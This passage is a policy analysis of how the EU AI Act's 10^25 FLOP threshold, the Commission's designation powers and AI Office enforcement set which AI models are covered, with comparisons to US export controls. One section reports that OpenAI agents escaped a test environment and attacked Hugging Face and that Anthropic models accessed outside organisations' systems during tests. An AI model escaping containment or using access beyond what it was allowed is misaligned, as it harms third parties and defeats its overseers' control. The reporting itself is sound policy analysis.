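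## How an unchanged threshold takes in more models

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, knew of only "a few" models above 10^25 operations in 2024. By mid-2025 it had identified 33, while the EU's threshold had not changed. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a threshold has to rise tenfold about every 17 months to keep pace with them. Coverage therefore widens if the Commission does nothing. The Commission has the power to raise the threshold, which would narrow coverage.

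### Counting the models above 10^25

Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, found few models at or above 10^25 operations at the end of March 2024. The largest in their database were GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) reported much the same that October, with no model above 10^26. By June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed more than 30 models above 10^25.

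Some of that jump comes from better counting. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B all came out before October 2024 and appear on the later list. Epoch AI's earlier databases mostly left out closed models, whose developers don't publish enough detail to calculate their compute. For the later list, Epoch estimated the compute of many closed models from that of models with similar benchmark scores.

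Of the 33 entries, Epoch labels nine high-precision, 14 low-precision and ten speculative, and eight of the speculative ones have no figure. Another 22 models probably fall below the threshold, but Epoch can't rule them out. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B above the EU's threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

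The list still had 33 models in late November 2026, none newer than mid-2025. This is almost certainly because Epoch stopped updating it, not because developers stopped training large models. Few public estimates exist for the closed models released in 2026, so outsiders cannot currently say how many models exceed the threshold. The Commission should have a better idea, since developers have to notify it. Epoch also includes models that their developers may not offer in the EU, so its list was never a count of the models the Act covers.

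Even so, the list shows which developers an unchanged threshold starts to cover. Alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, it includes Mistral, the French startup whose interests France defended in the negotiations, and the Saudi oil company Aramco, whose Metabrain model used an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

### What the forecasts expect

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) uses Epoch's data on notable models to project how training compute will be distributed across the models released each year, then counts the simulated models above each threshold. It forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Both ranges are 90% intervals.

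Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) made a similar forecast for 10^26. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumed that other models would be distributed below it as they have been since 2010. In the median scenario, about 30 notable models exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. The figure for the start of 2027 is about 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one.

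These figures probably understate a regulator's workload. Epoch counts a base model and everything developed from it as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 are a single entry. It also misses many models well behind the frontier, because few of them are notable enough for the database.

Even in the conservative scenario, where investment in the largest training cluster levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year come close to the frontier, 61 models exceed 10^26 operations by 2030. Once one developer has trained a model at a given scale, others follow as chips get cheaper. The number of models above an older threshold, 10^23 operations, has already risen quickly. Epoch had confirmed 81 by the end of March 2024 and more than 200 by that October, and by May 2025 it thought at least 324 were likely to be above the threshold. Part of that rise came from more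 thorough searching.

Erben and colleagues warned that, on aggressive projections, hundreds of models could pass 10^25 as early as 2026. In September 2026, Bertin Martens of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, said he expected hundreds over the next few years. He added that nobody yet knew how the AI Office and the Commission would supervise them, according to udn's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準*.

### How far the threshold would have to rise

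If the largest runs grow by a factor *g* each year, a threshold must grow at the same rate to stay at the same fraction of them. It then rises tenfold every log 10 / log *g* years, which at fivefold growth is 1.43 years, or about 17 months. The Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months before December 2026. To keep pace with fivefold annual growth over that period, a threshold of 10^25 would have had to rise by a factor of 5^(28/12), or about 43, to 4.3 × 10^26.

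The answer is quite sensitive to the growth rate:

| Yearly growth of the largest runs | Time for a tenfold rise | Rise from August 2024 to December 2026 | Equivalent of 10^25 in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 17 months | 43-fold | 4.3 × 10^26 |
| 4.6-fold | 18 months | 35-fold | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| 4-fold | 20 months | 25-fold | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 13-fold | 1.3 × 10^26 |
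| 2-fold | 40 months | 5-fold | 5.0 × 10^25 |

Epoch's median scenario uses 4.6-fold annual growth, and Heim and Koessler use fourfold. Without estimates for the closed models of 2026, nobody outside the industry can tell which row describes the past year. The calculation also depends on the start date. Negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, and three years of fivefold annual growth from then would justify raising the threshold 125-fold.

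The compute used in the largest training runs appears to have grown quickly at first, judging by the one large run with a fairly good estimate. When the Act entered into force, the largest model on Epoch's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold was a fifth of the largest known run. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch estimates at 4.6 × 10^26. A threshold at a fifth of that would have been 9.2 × 10^25, close to the 10^26 that Spain had first proposed.

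### Why doing nothing widens coverage

The frontier moves so fast that officials who wanted to cover more models wouldn't need to lower the threshold. Raising it would reduce coverage. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a numerical compute estimate, a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded 23, leaving Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4.

The Commission's inaction is therefore very weak evidence of whether its officials want more coverage. Leaving the threshold to legislators would not by itself have changed the result. A critic who mainly wants coverage to stay narrow has reason to support giving officials the power to raise a threshold, and perhaps a deadline for using it. The same critic can still object to letting them lower it. A law could allow increases by regulation and require new legislation for cuts, though none of the AI laws and bills discussed so far was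 designed that way.

### The case for leaving the threshold alone, or lowering it

The arithmetic above assumes that the threshold should follow the frontier. Some people think it should follow danger instead, which would mean lowering it as algorithms become more efficient. Epoch reports estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. To keep covering models as capable as those trained with 10^25 operations in August 2024, the threshold would have had to fall to between 2 × 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^24 by December 2026.

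The two purposes now require thresholds at least 170 times apart, and about 2,100 times apart at the upper estimate of algorithmic progress, so no single threshold serves both. Erben and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide whether the EU wants to see the newest models early or to cover every model at a given level of capability. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the first, as explained in the previous section, but its references to systemic risk give the second some support.

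Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, makes training compute a poorer guide to capability. Erben and colleagues, like the Commission's guidelines, would not count the compute used to train the larger model, so the small model's total can be far lower than the compute that went into producing its abilities.

Work done after the main training run has a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite research in which such enhancements improved a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would have. A model trained with 10^25 operations might then perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, but a threshold of 10^26 would still exempt it. DeepSeek reportedly spent about 20% of R1's compute on this later stage. But frontier developers use these techniques too, so the gap between the leaders and the rest may stay roughly the same. Erben and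 colleagues would count the compute used to run a model only when developers build it into training, because other use happens downstream.

A higher threshold could also be easier to avoid. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one. For practicality, they would count only the largest component, giving 10^25 operations instead of 10^26. They acknowledge that this could let developers hide compute. It matters little under today's threshold, since a component slightly above 10^25 is enough for coverage, but the combined model would not be covered if the threshold were 10^26. They found no evidence that developers were doing this or that it would save them compute, so the risk is more a reason to watch the counting rules than to keep the current threshold.

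The most important objection to raising the threshold is that a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become less useful for that purpose when a competitor releases a better one. If models trained with 10^25 floating-point operations were dangerous in 2024, raising the threshold in 2026 would release their developers from their duties while the models were still in use, possibly by many more people.

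Supporters of a higher threshold argue that society adapts, since defenders can use newer models to find and fix the weaknesses that older ones exploit. Heim and Koessler list adaptation among the factors that should influence the threshold, but they also list the number and skill of malicious actors, which could grow. Supporters also argue that the older models may never have been very dangerous. Erben and colleagues think the previous generation "likely do not pose systemic risks", but they offer this as a judgement and say elsewhere that the link between capability and systemic risk remains poorly understood.

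Without published test results for models between 10^25 and 10^26, the argument for raising the threshold rests more on the definition in the Act and on the regulator's workload than on proof that those models are safe. That is still a reasonable basis, because checking hundreds of ordinary models could leave the regulator less time for the few most likely to be dangerous.

### What the Joint Research Centre study recommends

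The study by Erben and colleagues, which the EU's Publications Office released in October 2025, is the most detailed advice the Commission has had published on the subject. It gives the opinions of outside experts and doesn't bind the Commission or the Joint Research Centre. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would raise it to 10^26.

They suggest that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year with technical experts. Each review would cover how many models the threshold captures, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient algorithms have become. Because training compute roughly doubles every six months, each new threshold would have to allow for a twofold increase to last until the next review.

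The authority would publish a projected range for future thresholds so that developers wouldn't be surprised in the middle of a training run. The projections wouldn't be binding, but a company planning a run of two to six months could see roughly where the threshold would be when the run ended. The study also mentions emergency changes after a technical breakthrough and minimum intervals between ordinary changes.

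The authors tentatively prefer having a permanent expert body assess the threshold continuously to reviewing it on fixed dates. Such a body would build up knowledge and could respond quickly, whereas companies can time their releases and disclosures around fixed dates. But developers would have less certainty, and officials would have much more discretion, because they would decide both when to reconsider the threshold and where to put it. Someone worried about mission creep would therefore probably prefer fixed dates. The authors accept that continuous assessment needs safeguards for transparency and accountability, but leave most of the design open.

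If older models stay covered, the recommended figure may already be too low for the study's own target. On Epoch's median forecast, about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 by the start of 2027. At fivefold annual growth, the threshold would have to rise to about 6.5 × 10^26 by December 2026 to keep the position that 10^26 had in October 2025. Two reviews a year would have detected this, but they would be awkward to combine with a procedure in which each delegated act normally waits three months for objections.

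Erben and colleagues regard lowering the threshold as a last resort. For unusually capable models below it, they would rely mainly on the Commission's power to designate individual models.

### Other ways to draw the line

A legislature could reduce the need for repeated decisions by indexing the threshold, either multiplying it by a set factor each year or tying it to the measured growth of frontier training runs. A set factor leaves officials almost nothing to decide, but errors compound. If the law assumes fivefold annual growth and the largest runs grow only threefold, after three years the threshold has risen 125-fold and the largest runs 27-fold. The threshold is then more than four times too high and could exclude every model. Tying it to measured growth avoids this but requires someone to choose the data, most of which developers keep secret.

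A relative threshold, such as one-tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, compares each model with its competitors. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that such a threshold would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number captured by a fixed threshold would grow faster each year. But a relative threshold can change abruptly. By Epoch's figures, it would have jumped from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP when xAI released Grok-3, and only six of the 25 models with numerical estimates would have remained above it.

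Officials would then have to decide whether to believe a developer's claim about a record-breaking run, since one exaggerated figure could free that developer's competitors from their duties. They would also need a rule for older models. Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it came out. Under that definition, a model would stay covered for good, and the number of covered models would keep growing, though at a more even pace. If the law instead applied the current threshold to every model, older ones would drop out even if many people still used them.

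Thresholds based on money or company size work differently. SB 1047's $100 million cost floor would have risen in compute terms as prices fell, but much more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs. Erben and colleagues estimate that the price of compute falls about 1.35-fold a year. At that rate, a fixed sum buys roughly twice as many operations after 28 months, while fivefold annual growth makes the largest runs 43 times bigger. A cost floor exempts developers with little money, but it covers more and more models as the industry spends more.

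A revenue test, like the $500 million one in California's SB 53, is easier to apply because officials can check the figure in a company's accounts and have little to interpret beyond which affiliates to include. But revenue doesn't show how dangerous a model is.

| Design | What changes coverage | What officials still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | More models pass it each year | Whether and when to change it, if the law lets them |
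| Indexed number | The gap between the index and real growth | Nothing under a set factor; the choice of data if it follows measured growth |
| Relative to the largest run or the top ten | New records by leading developers | Which compute figures to believe, and how to treat older models |
| Company revenue | Growth of firms and inflation | Which affiliates count |

Capability tests would measure what most people care about, and Heim and Koessler see a case for combining them with compute. They would also add the number of users, to catch widely used models that are not the most advanced. Test results and user numbers are not available before training, so compute would still have to be the first filter. Benchmark results depend on how the tester words the questions and on which tests the regulator chooses, so this combination would give officials more discretion than any design in the table.

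## The EU's power to name models, and the AI Office's growing job

Since August 2025, the Commission has had the power to bring individual models into the AI Act's upper tier without changing the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It can designate a model however little compute the developer used. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have designated any.

Its AI Office, which supervises GPAI models, still has more work than before. Parliament and the Council gave it more AI systems to oversee in 2026, and in August it began sending developers formal requests for information. Most of this work concerns companies the Act already covered. The hardest case for the mission-creep argument is the Commission's claim that the Act can apply to a model that escapes during testing.

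### How the Commission would designate a model

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission designate a model whose developer should have reported it and didn't. That only enforces the coverage legislators intended. The article also lets the Commission designate models that no developer had to report, which could widen coverage. The legal standard in Article 51, as reproduced in *EU AI Act*, requires "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to the high-impact capabilities that put other models in the upper tier.

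To decide whether a model meets that standard, the Commission looks at seven criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market
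- the number of registered end users

The Annex sets no weights for its criteria. The recital on designation, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, provides only for "an overall assessment".

The only number in the Annex is for a model's reach. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Spain had put the same figure in the main article in its November 2023 draft. The EU has tens of millions of businesses, so a popular model could pass 10,000 quite easily. But passing it settles only one of the seven criteria, and the Commission would still have to find that the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models.

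The Commission can amend the Annex by delegated act, "specifying and updating the criteria". If it tried to cut the 10,000 figure to 1,000, Parliament or the Council could object, as they could to a new compute threshold. Neither can veto the designation of an individual model. Designation is therefore the less supervised way to widen coverage, but it is slow, because bringing in 50 models would take 50 decisions and each developer could challenge the decision on its model in the EU's courts.

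A designated developer can ask the Commission to reassess its model six months after the designation. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but may decline to reassess the model. If the Commission designates a model on January 15, 2027, the developer can first request a reassessment on July 15. If the Commission then reassesses the model and keeps the designation on September 1, the developer must wait another six months, until March 2028, to ask again.

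Because the reasons must be new, this procedure doesn't help a developer that thinks the original decision was wrong. That developer would have to sue, normally within two months. The procedure works best for a model designated for its capabilities, which may soon fall behind the frontier as competitors advance. Competitors' progress doesn't help in this way if the model was designated for its popularity.

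### The Scientific Panel's alerts

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or in response to a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts. An alert is a reasoned warning to the AI Office that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the EU. The Commission doesn't have to act on it.

The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. They serve renewable 24-month terms, and no country may have more than three members. The Commission says most are academics and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. Yoshua Bengio, who supported revising the compute threshold in 2025, is a member.

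Niskanen's theory barely applies to these experts, who gain no budget or staff when the upper tier grows. They may still favour wider coverage, because many of them study AI risks for a living and an unnecessary alert does them little harm. The procedure also favours wider coverage, because it gives experts a formal way to get a model into the tier, while Article 52 gives them no equivalent for getting one out. They could still recommend a removal informally, since they advise the AI Office on classification.

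Experts chosen by the Commission use alerts to ask it to do more. Alerts therefore also differ from the complaints that McCubbins and Schwartz compared to a fire alarm, in which the people an agency affects ask the legislature to restrain it.

### What the Commission has done with the power

As of early December 2026, no Commission announcement of a designation or a qualified alert had come to light, nor had a published list of upper-tier models. Article 52 requires the Commission to ensure that such a list exists and to keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information, but sets no deadline.

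The Act presumes that any model above 10^25 operations offered in the EU belongs in the tier, so the tier can include models even without a published list. But without the list, outsiders can't check how many models the Commission treats as covered, whether it has accepted any developer's argument for an exemption, or whether it has designated a model without publicizing it. The missing list is a more serious failing than the absence of designations, because the Commission must publish the list but can choose whether to designate a model.

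The record so far is weak evidence of restraint. The panel had existed for only six months. When it met in Brussels on November 23, it was still working out the scope of its first projects, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. There may also have been few good candidates. The leading American developers train their best models with far more than 10^25 operations, so the Act covers those models anyway. DeepSeek released the best-known candidate, R1, seven months before the designation power applied.

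### Adding models because many people use them

If officials wanted a much larger upper tier, reach would be the criterion to use. A widely used model can do large-scale harm without being especially capable. For example, a small bias in how a model describes job applicants matters more when thousands of employers rely on that model.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Fernandez Llorca, Noroozian and Gomez, 2025) proposes measuring a model's reach by the number of people who interact with it directly through an app, a website or an API, the connection that lets other software call the model. Developers above a reporting threshold would send the regulator their user figures, and a second, calibrated threshold would help decide whether the model belonged in the upper tier. Reach would complement compute, capability and safety tests.

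The study belongs to the same series as the one by Erben and colleagues. The Joint Research Centre (2025) assembled an international pool of experts for the series between September 2024 and June 2025, and worked closely with the AI Office. Commission staff have therefore heard the idea, but the Commission hasn't adopted it.

Suppose a company trained a model with 5 × 10^24 operations two years ago, and 50 million Europeans now use it in a messaging app. Neither the compute threshold nor a capability test would put it in the systemic-risk tier, since it used too little compute and the best models are far ahead of it. A trigger based on reach could, and its developer would then have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. A more powerful model that had passed 10^25 operations would not be exempt for having only 2,000 users, because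 the reach trigger would only add models to the tier.

Measuring reach would miss some popular models. A developer can count the people who use its own website, but it may not know how many run a model it has released for download. The presumption about 10,000 business users has a similar weakness, because it refers to registered users and nobody has to register to run a downloaded model. A trigger based on reach would therefore fall mostly on consumer apps and paid services.

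It is uncertain whether the Commission could lawfully designate a model for its reach alone. Article 51 accepts an equivalent "impact" in place of equivalent capabilities, and two of the seven criteria in Annex XIII concern users. The Commission also wrote in 2024 that systemic risks can come from "other models that have an equivalent impact", and gave harmful discrimination at scale as an example. But the Act defines a systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so the developer of a popular but unremarkable model could argue that the model's risks come from its number of users, not from such capabilities.

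That argument seems strong enough to make it risky for the Commission to designate a model for its reach alone. A widely used model that was also near the frontier would be a safer choice. If the Commission designated ordinary models because they were popular, critics would have their clearest example of mission creep under the Act, since officials would be extending the upper tier beyond the advanced models for which legislators created it.

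The Commission already designates services by their number of users under the Digital Services Act, which puts its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT after deciding that it was partly a search engine, because it can search the web to answer a question. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users for that function, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, and no AI assistant had been designated before.

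That decision is some evidence that Commission officials will read a definition broadly to cover a new product. But they had help that the AI Act doesn't give them, because legislators had fixed the 45 million figure and OpenAI had itself reported a number well above it.

### Who counts as a developer of a general-purpose model

In practice, the Commission has affected coverage more through its guidelines, which deal mainly with the lower tier. Every GPAI developer must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains. The Act doesn't specify how much compute makes a model general-purpose, so officials had to choose a figure.

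In April 2025 the Commission consulted on an indicative figure of 10^22 operations. The final guidelines in July raised it to 10^23 and added that the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The tenfold increase excluded many small models that the April proposal would have covered. The examples below estimate compute at six operations per parameter per token and use Heim and Koessler's optimistic price for compute.

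| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Cost of compute | Above 10^22 (April) | Above 10^23 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 | $4,000 | No | No |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10^22 | $8,000 | Yes | No |
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | $59,000 | Yes | No |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | $500,000 | Yes | Yes |

Startups, universities and small research groups benefited most. Under the April figure, a team could have become a GPAI developer by spending less than $10,000 on compute.

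The final threshold may even cover fewer models than legislators intended. One recital suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. A one-billion-parameter model would need to be trained on about 17 trillion tokens to pass 10^23 operations. Two trillion tokens is already a large amount by most standards, so the guidelines probably leave out some models that the recital would include.

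This episode offers evidence for both sides of the mission-creep argument. The Commission's opening proposal was broad, which fits the claim that officials favour more coverage. But after consultation, officials raised the figure tenfold in three months, even though they were free to choose it, which counts against the argument. Parliament and the Council can't veto the guidelines, so consultation worked as an informal check where no formal one existed.

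The figure is only indicative. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* that the Commission declined to give an exhaustive method for deciding what counts as a GPAI model. A model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech would not count because it does one narrow task, while a general model trained with slightly fewer than 10^23 operations might.

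Passive widening affects this threshold too. By Epoch AI's count, hundreds of models had probably passed 10^23 operations before the Commission adopted that figure. As compute gets cheaper, more small developers will pass it unless officials raise it again.

### The one-third rule for modified models

The guidelines also make a company that adapts someone else's model responsible for it as a GPAI developer if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. If the original model is in the upper tier, the company takes on the upper tier's duties as well. For other models, its duties cover only the modification.

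Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so another company would have to use more than a third of that, about 1.27 × 10^25, to become responsible for a modified version. That much compute would cost about $8.9 million at Heim and Koessler's price. Even fairly ambitious modifications can stay below this limit. The later training that turned DeepSeek's base model into R1 reportedly took about 20% of the total compute, a quarter as much as the base model, so another company could have done it without exceeding the limit.

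A company that modifies a model often can't find out how much compute the original developer used. When it can't, the guidelines instead use a third of 10^25 operations for models in the upper tier and a third of 10^23 for others.

The rule spares nearly everyone who fine-tunes a large model, but it has a rather odd effect on smaller models. A firm could spend $5 million adapting Llama 3.1 405B without becoming a GPAI developer. A firm that spent $25,000 adapting a model trained with 10^23 operations would become one, because it would have used more than a third as much compute as the original training. The second firm would have only the lower tier's duties, but that is still more than the first would have.

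As with SB 1047, a short round of fine-tuning might strip out a model's safeguards using a tiny fraction of the compute it took to train. The one-third rule leaves the person who does this outside the GPAI duties. Officials worried about dangerous modifications could have chosen a much lower fraction, but they accepted this gap rather than risk bringing in thousands of small developers.

### More systems to supervise

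In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI gave the AI Office a larger share of the Act's enforcement. The Office now oversees AI systems built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, as well as those built into the very large platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act. National authorities enforce the rules for other AI systems, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

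If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool based on one of its own models, the AI Office would supervise it, but a German authority would supervise an identical tool that a German software company built on the same model. Both tools had to meet the Act's requirements before the Omnibus, which changed who supervises some systems but not which systems the requirements cover.

This makes the AI Office more important, and budget-maximizing officials would presumably welcome it. The Commission proposed the Omnibus, so a critic can fairly say that officials helped enlarge their own role. But Parliament and the Council had to pass it, and they could have left those systems with national authorities. The transfer is better evidence of what the Commission will ask legislators for than of how it uses power they have already delegated.

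The Commission keeps some control over the boundary because the Omnibus refers to platforms designated under the Digital Services Act, and the Commission makes those designations. When it designated Reddit and Roblox on August 31, it also appears to have moved any AI systems built into them from national supervision to the AI Office. Both companies had reported more than 45 million users, so officials had little discretion. A borderline service would be a better test of that discretion, as ChatGPT was for the definition of a search engine. But the AI Office gained little in that case, since OpenAI also makes the underlying models.

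In October, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement. If the AI Office is short of staff, it has little reason to look for additional models, which would fit Niskanen's revised theory better than his original one.

### The requests for information

The Commission gained the power to enforce the GPAI rules on August 2, 2026. It can now restrict access to a model in the EU and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29.

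Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. These companies were asked to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. Developers must answer, and the Commission can fine them for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

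None of this widened the Act's coverage. Legislators wrote the power to request information into it in 2024, and officials used that power on companies they already considered covered. The requests show how many companies the lower tier reaches, since more than 30 had drawn attention for the same omission.

The AI Office acted within four weeks of gaining these powers, whereas the Commission had left its review of the compute threshold unfinished for well over a year. The difference may be procedural, because a request for information needs no consultation with national experts and no three-month wait for objections. It could also reflect priorities, since the Commission ranked the procedural rules for enforcement first in its February 2026 plans.

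The AI Office then turned to a series of accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

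Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in Lisbon that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on November 6, asking how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she called information requests the usual first step and said investigations could follow. The Scientific Panel, which had held a special meeting on such incidents in October, contributed some of the questions.

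The companies replied on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

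### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the two cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Lawyers Constantin mentions think the exemption puts the tests outside the Act's scope.

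A Commission official gave a different answer, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico calls this a broad interpretation and writes that it could lead to the first legal disputes between the Commission and the companies.

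Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could also be grounds for a case as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek points to the article that requires developers in the upper tier to assess and reduce risks arising from a model's development. This theory would cover more cases than the official's, because a developer could break the law by assessing risks badly inside its own laboratory even if nothing escaped.

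The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Developers often have to notify it about a large model long before release, so one duty already applies to unreleased models. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But that phrase seems to refer to planned trials, and notifying officials is a much lighter duty than managing risks throughout development.

This is the closest the Commission has come so far to actively widening the Act's scope by interpretation. OpenAI and Anthropic would have duties for their released models anyway, but an unreleased model that escaped would become covered too. Whether that is mission creep depends on how one reads the purpose of the upper tier. The Commission's 2024 explanation of systemic risk includes "unintended issues of control over autonomous general-purpose AI models", which describes the summer's incidents fairly well. On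 that basis, covering an escaped model serves the law's purpose. A critic can reply that legislators also meant to exempt research, and that officials shouldn't be able to narrow that exemption each time a test goes wrong.

The official's version is easier to defend against that reply, because a model that has broken into another company's systems is no longer confined to research. If the risk rules applied to all internal testing, the exemption would cover much less. If the Commission opens proceedings and finds a breach, OpenAI or Anthropic could challenge the finding in the EU's courts, which make the final decision on how far the exemption goes.

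## Earlier powers to revise coverage in US export control and finance

US officials have been revising coverage in export control and finance for much longer than in AI, and they have both widened and narrowed it. Presidents repeatedly raised the speed above which a computer needed an export licence, so fewer machines needed one. The Commerce Department expanded its controls on AI chips in 2023 and again in January 2025, then dropped the second expansion four months later. A council of financial regulators put four companies under stricter supervision, but by late 2018 none of them remained under it.

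### The speed limit for supercomputer exports

Powerful computers can help design weapons as well as forecast the weather, so the United States has long required licences to export them to countries such as China and Russia. In the 1990s officials set the licensing threshold in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, trace the threshold back to 195 MTOPS in 1992.

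MTOPS measures one machine's theoretical speed, whereas training compute is a total number of operations. A machine rated at 2,000 MTOPS can perform two billion operations a second. A single A100 chip is more than 100,000 times faster, ignoring differences in number format.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. It required no licences for tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and essentially banned exports to tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq. Most of the later argument concerned tier 3, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. The administration set separate limits for civilian and military buyers in these countries until it merged the limits in 2000. The table gives the tier 3 limits in MTOPS.

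| Announced | Civilian buyers | Military buyers | Rise in the civilian limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 7.7-fold, from 195 |
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 4.7-fold |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 1.8-fold |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 1.6-fold |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 1.4-fold |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 3.0-fold |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 2.2-fold |

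*Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted seven revisions since 1993 to the performance limit for computer exports. Together they raised the limit nearly a thousandfold, and none lowered it.

Officials also gave up much of their own licensing work, which a bureau trying to maximize its caseload would not have done. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), the number of computer export licences they issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, after the first large increase in the threshold for civilian buyers. Exporters had to decide for themselves whether a sale needed a licence and screen their own customers.

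### Why presidents kept raising it

American officials raised the limit mainly because of advances in mass-market technology. By 2004, McLoughlin and Fergusson report, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. If the limit had stayed at 7,000, many ordinary office computers would have needed a licence for export to China. Raising it avoided the passive widening of coverage that the EU's unchanged threshold has produced.

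They even based some limits on computers that were not yet on sale. *Export Controls* (Johnson, 2000), testimony by a GAO official, explains that the 1999 limit for military buyers reflected the expected speed of computers with four and eight Intel Pentium processors, due on sale a year later. By 2001 the administration had promised to review the limits every six months because of mass-market computers, according to *High Performance Computers* (2001), a chapter of a Commerce Department report. Erben and colleagues later recommended reviewing the EU's threshold at the same interval.

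Manufacturers pressed for these increases, arguing that foreign rivals would take any sale they lost and that they needed the revenue to develop the next generation of machines. When President Clinton raised the limits in July 1999, he claimed that both the computer industry and national security would otherwise suffer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*.

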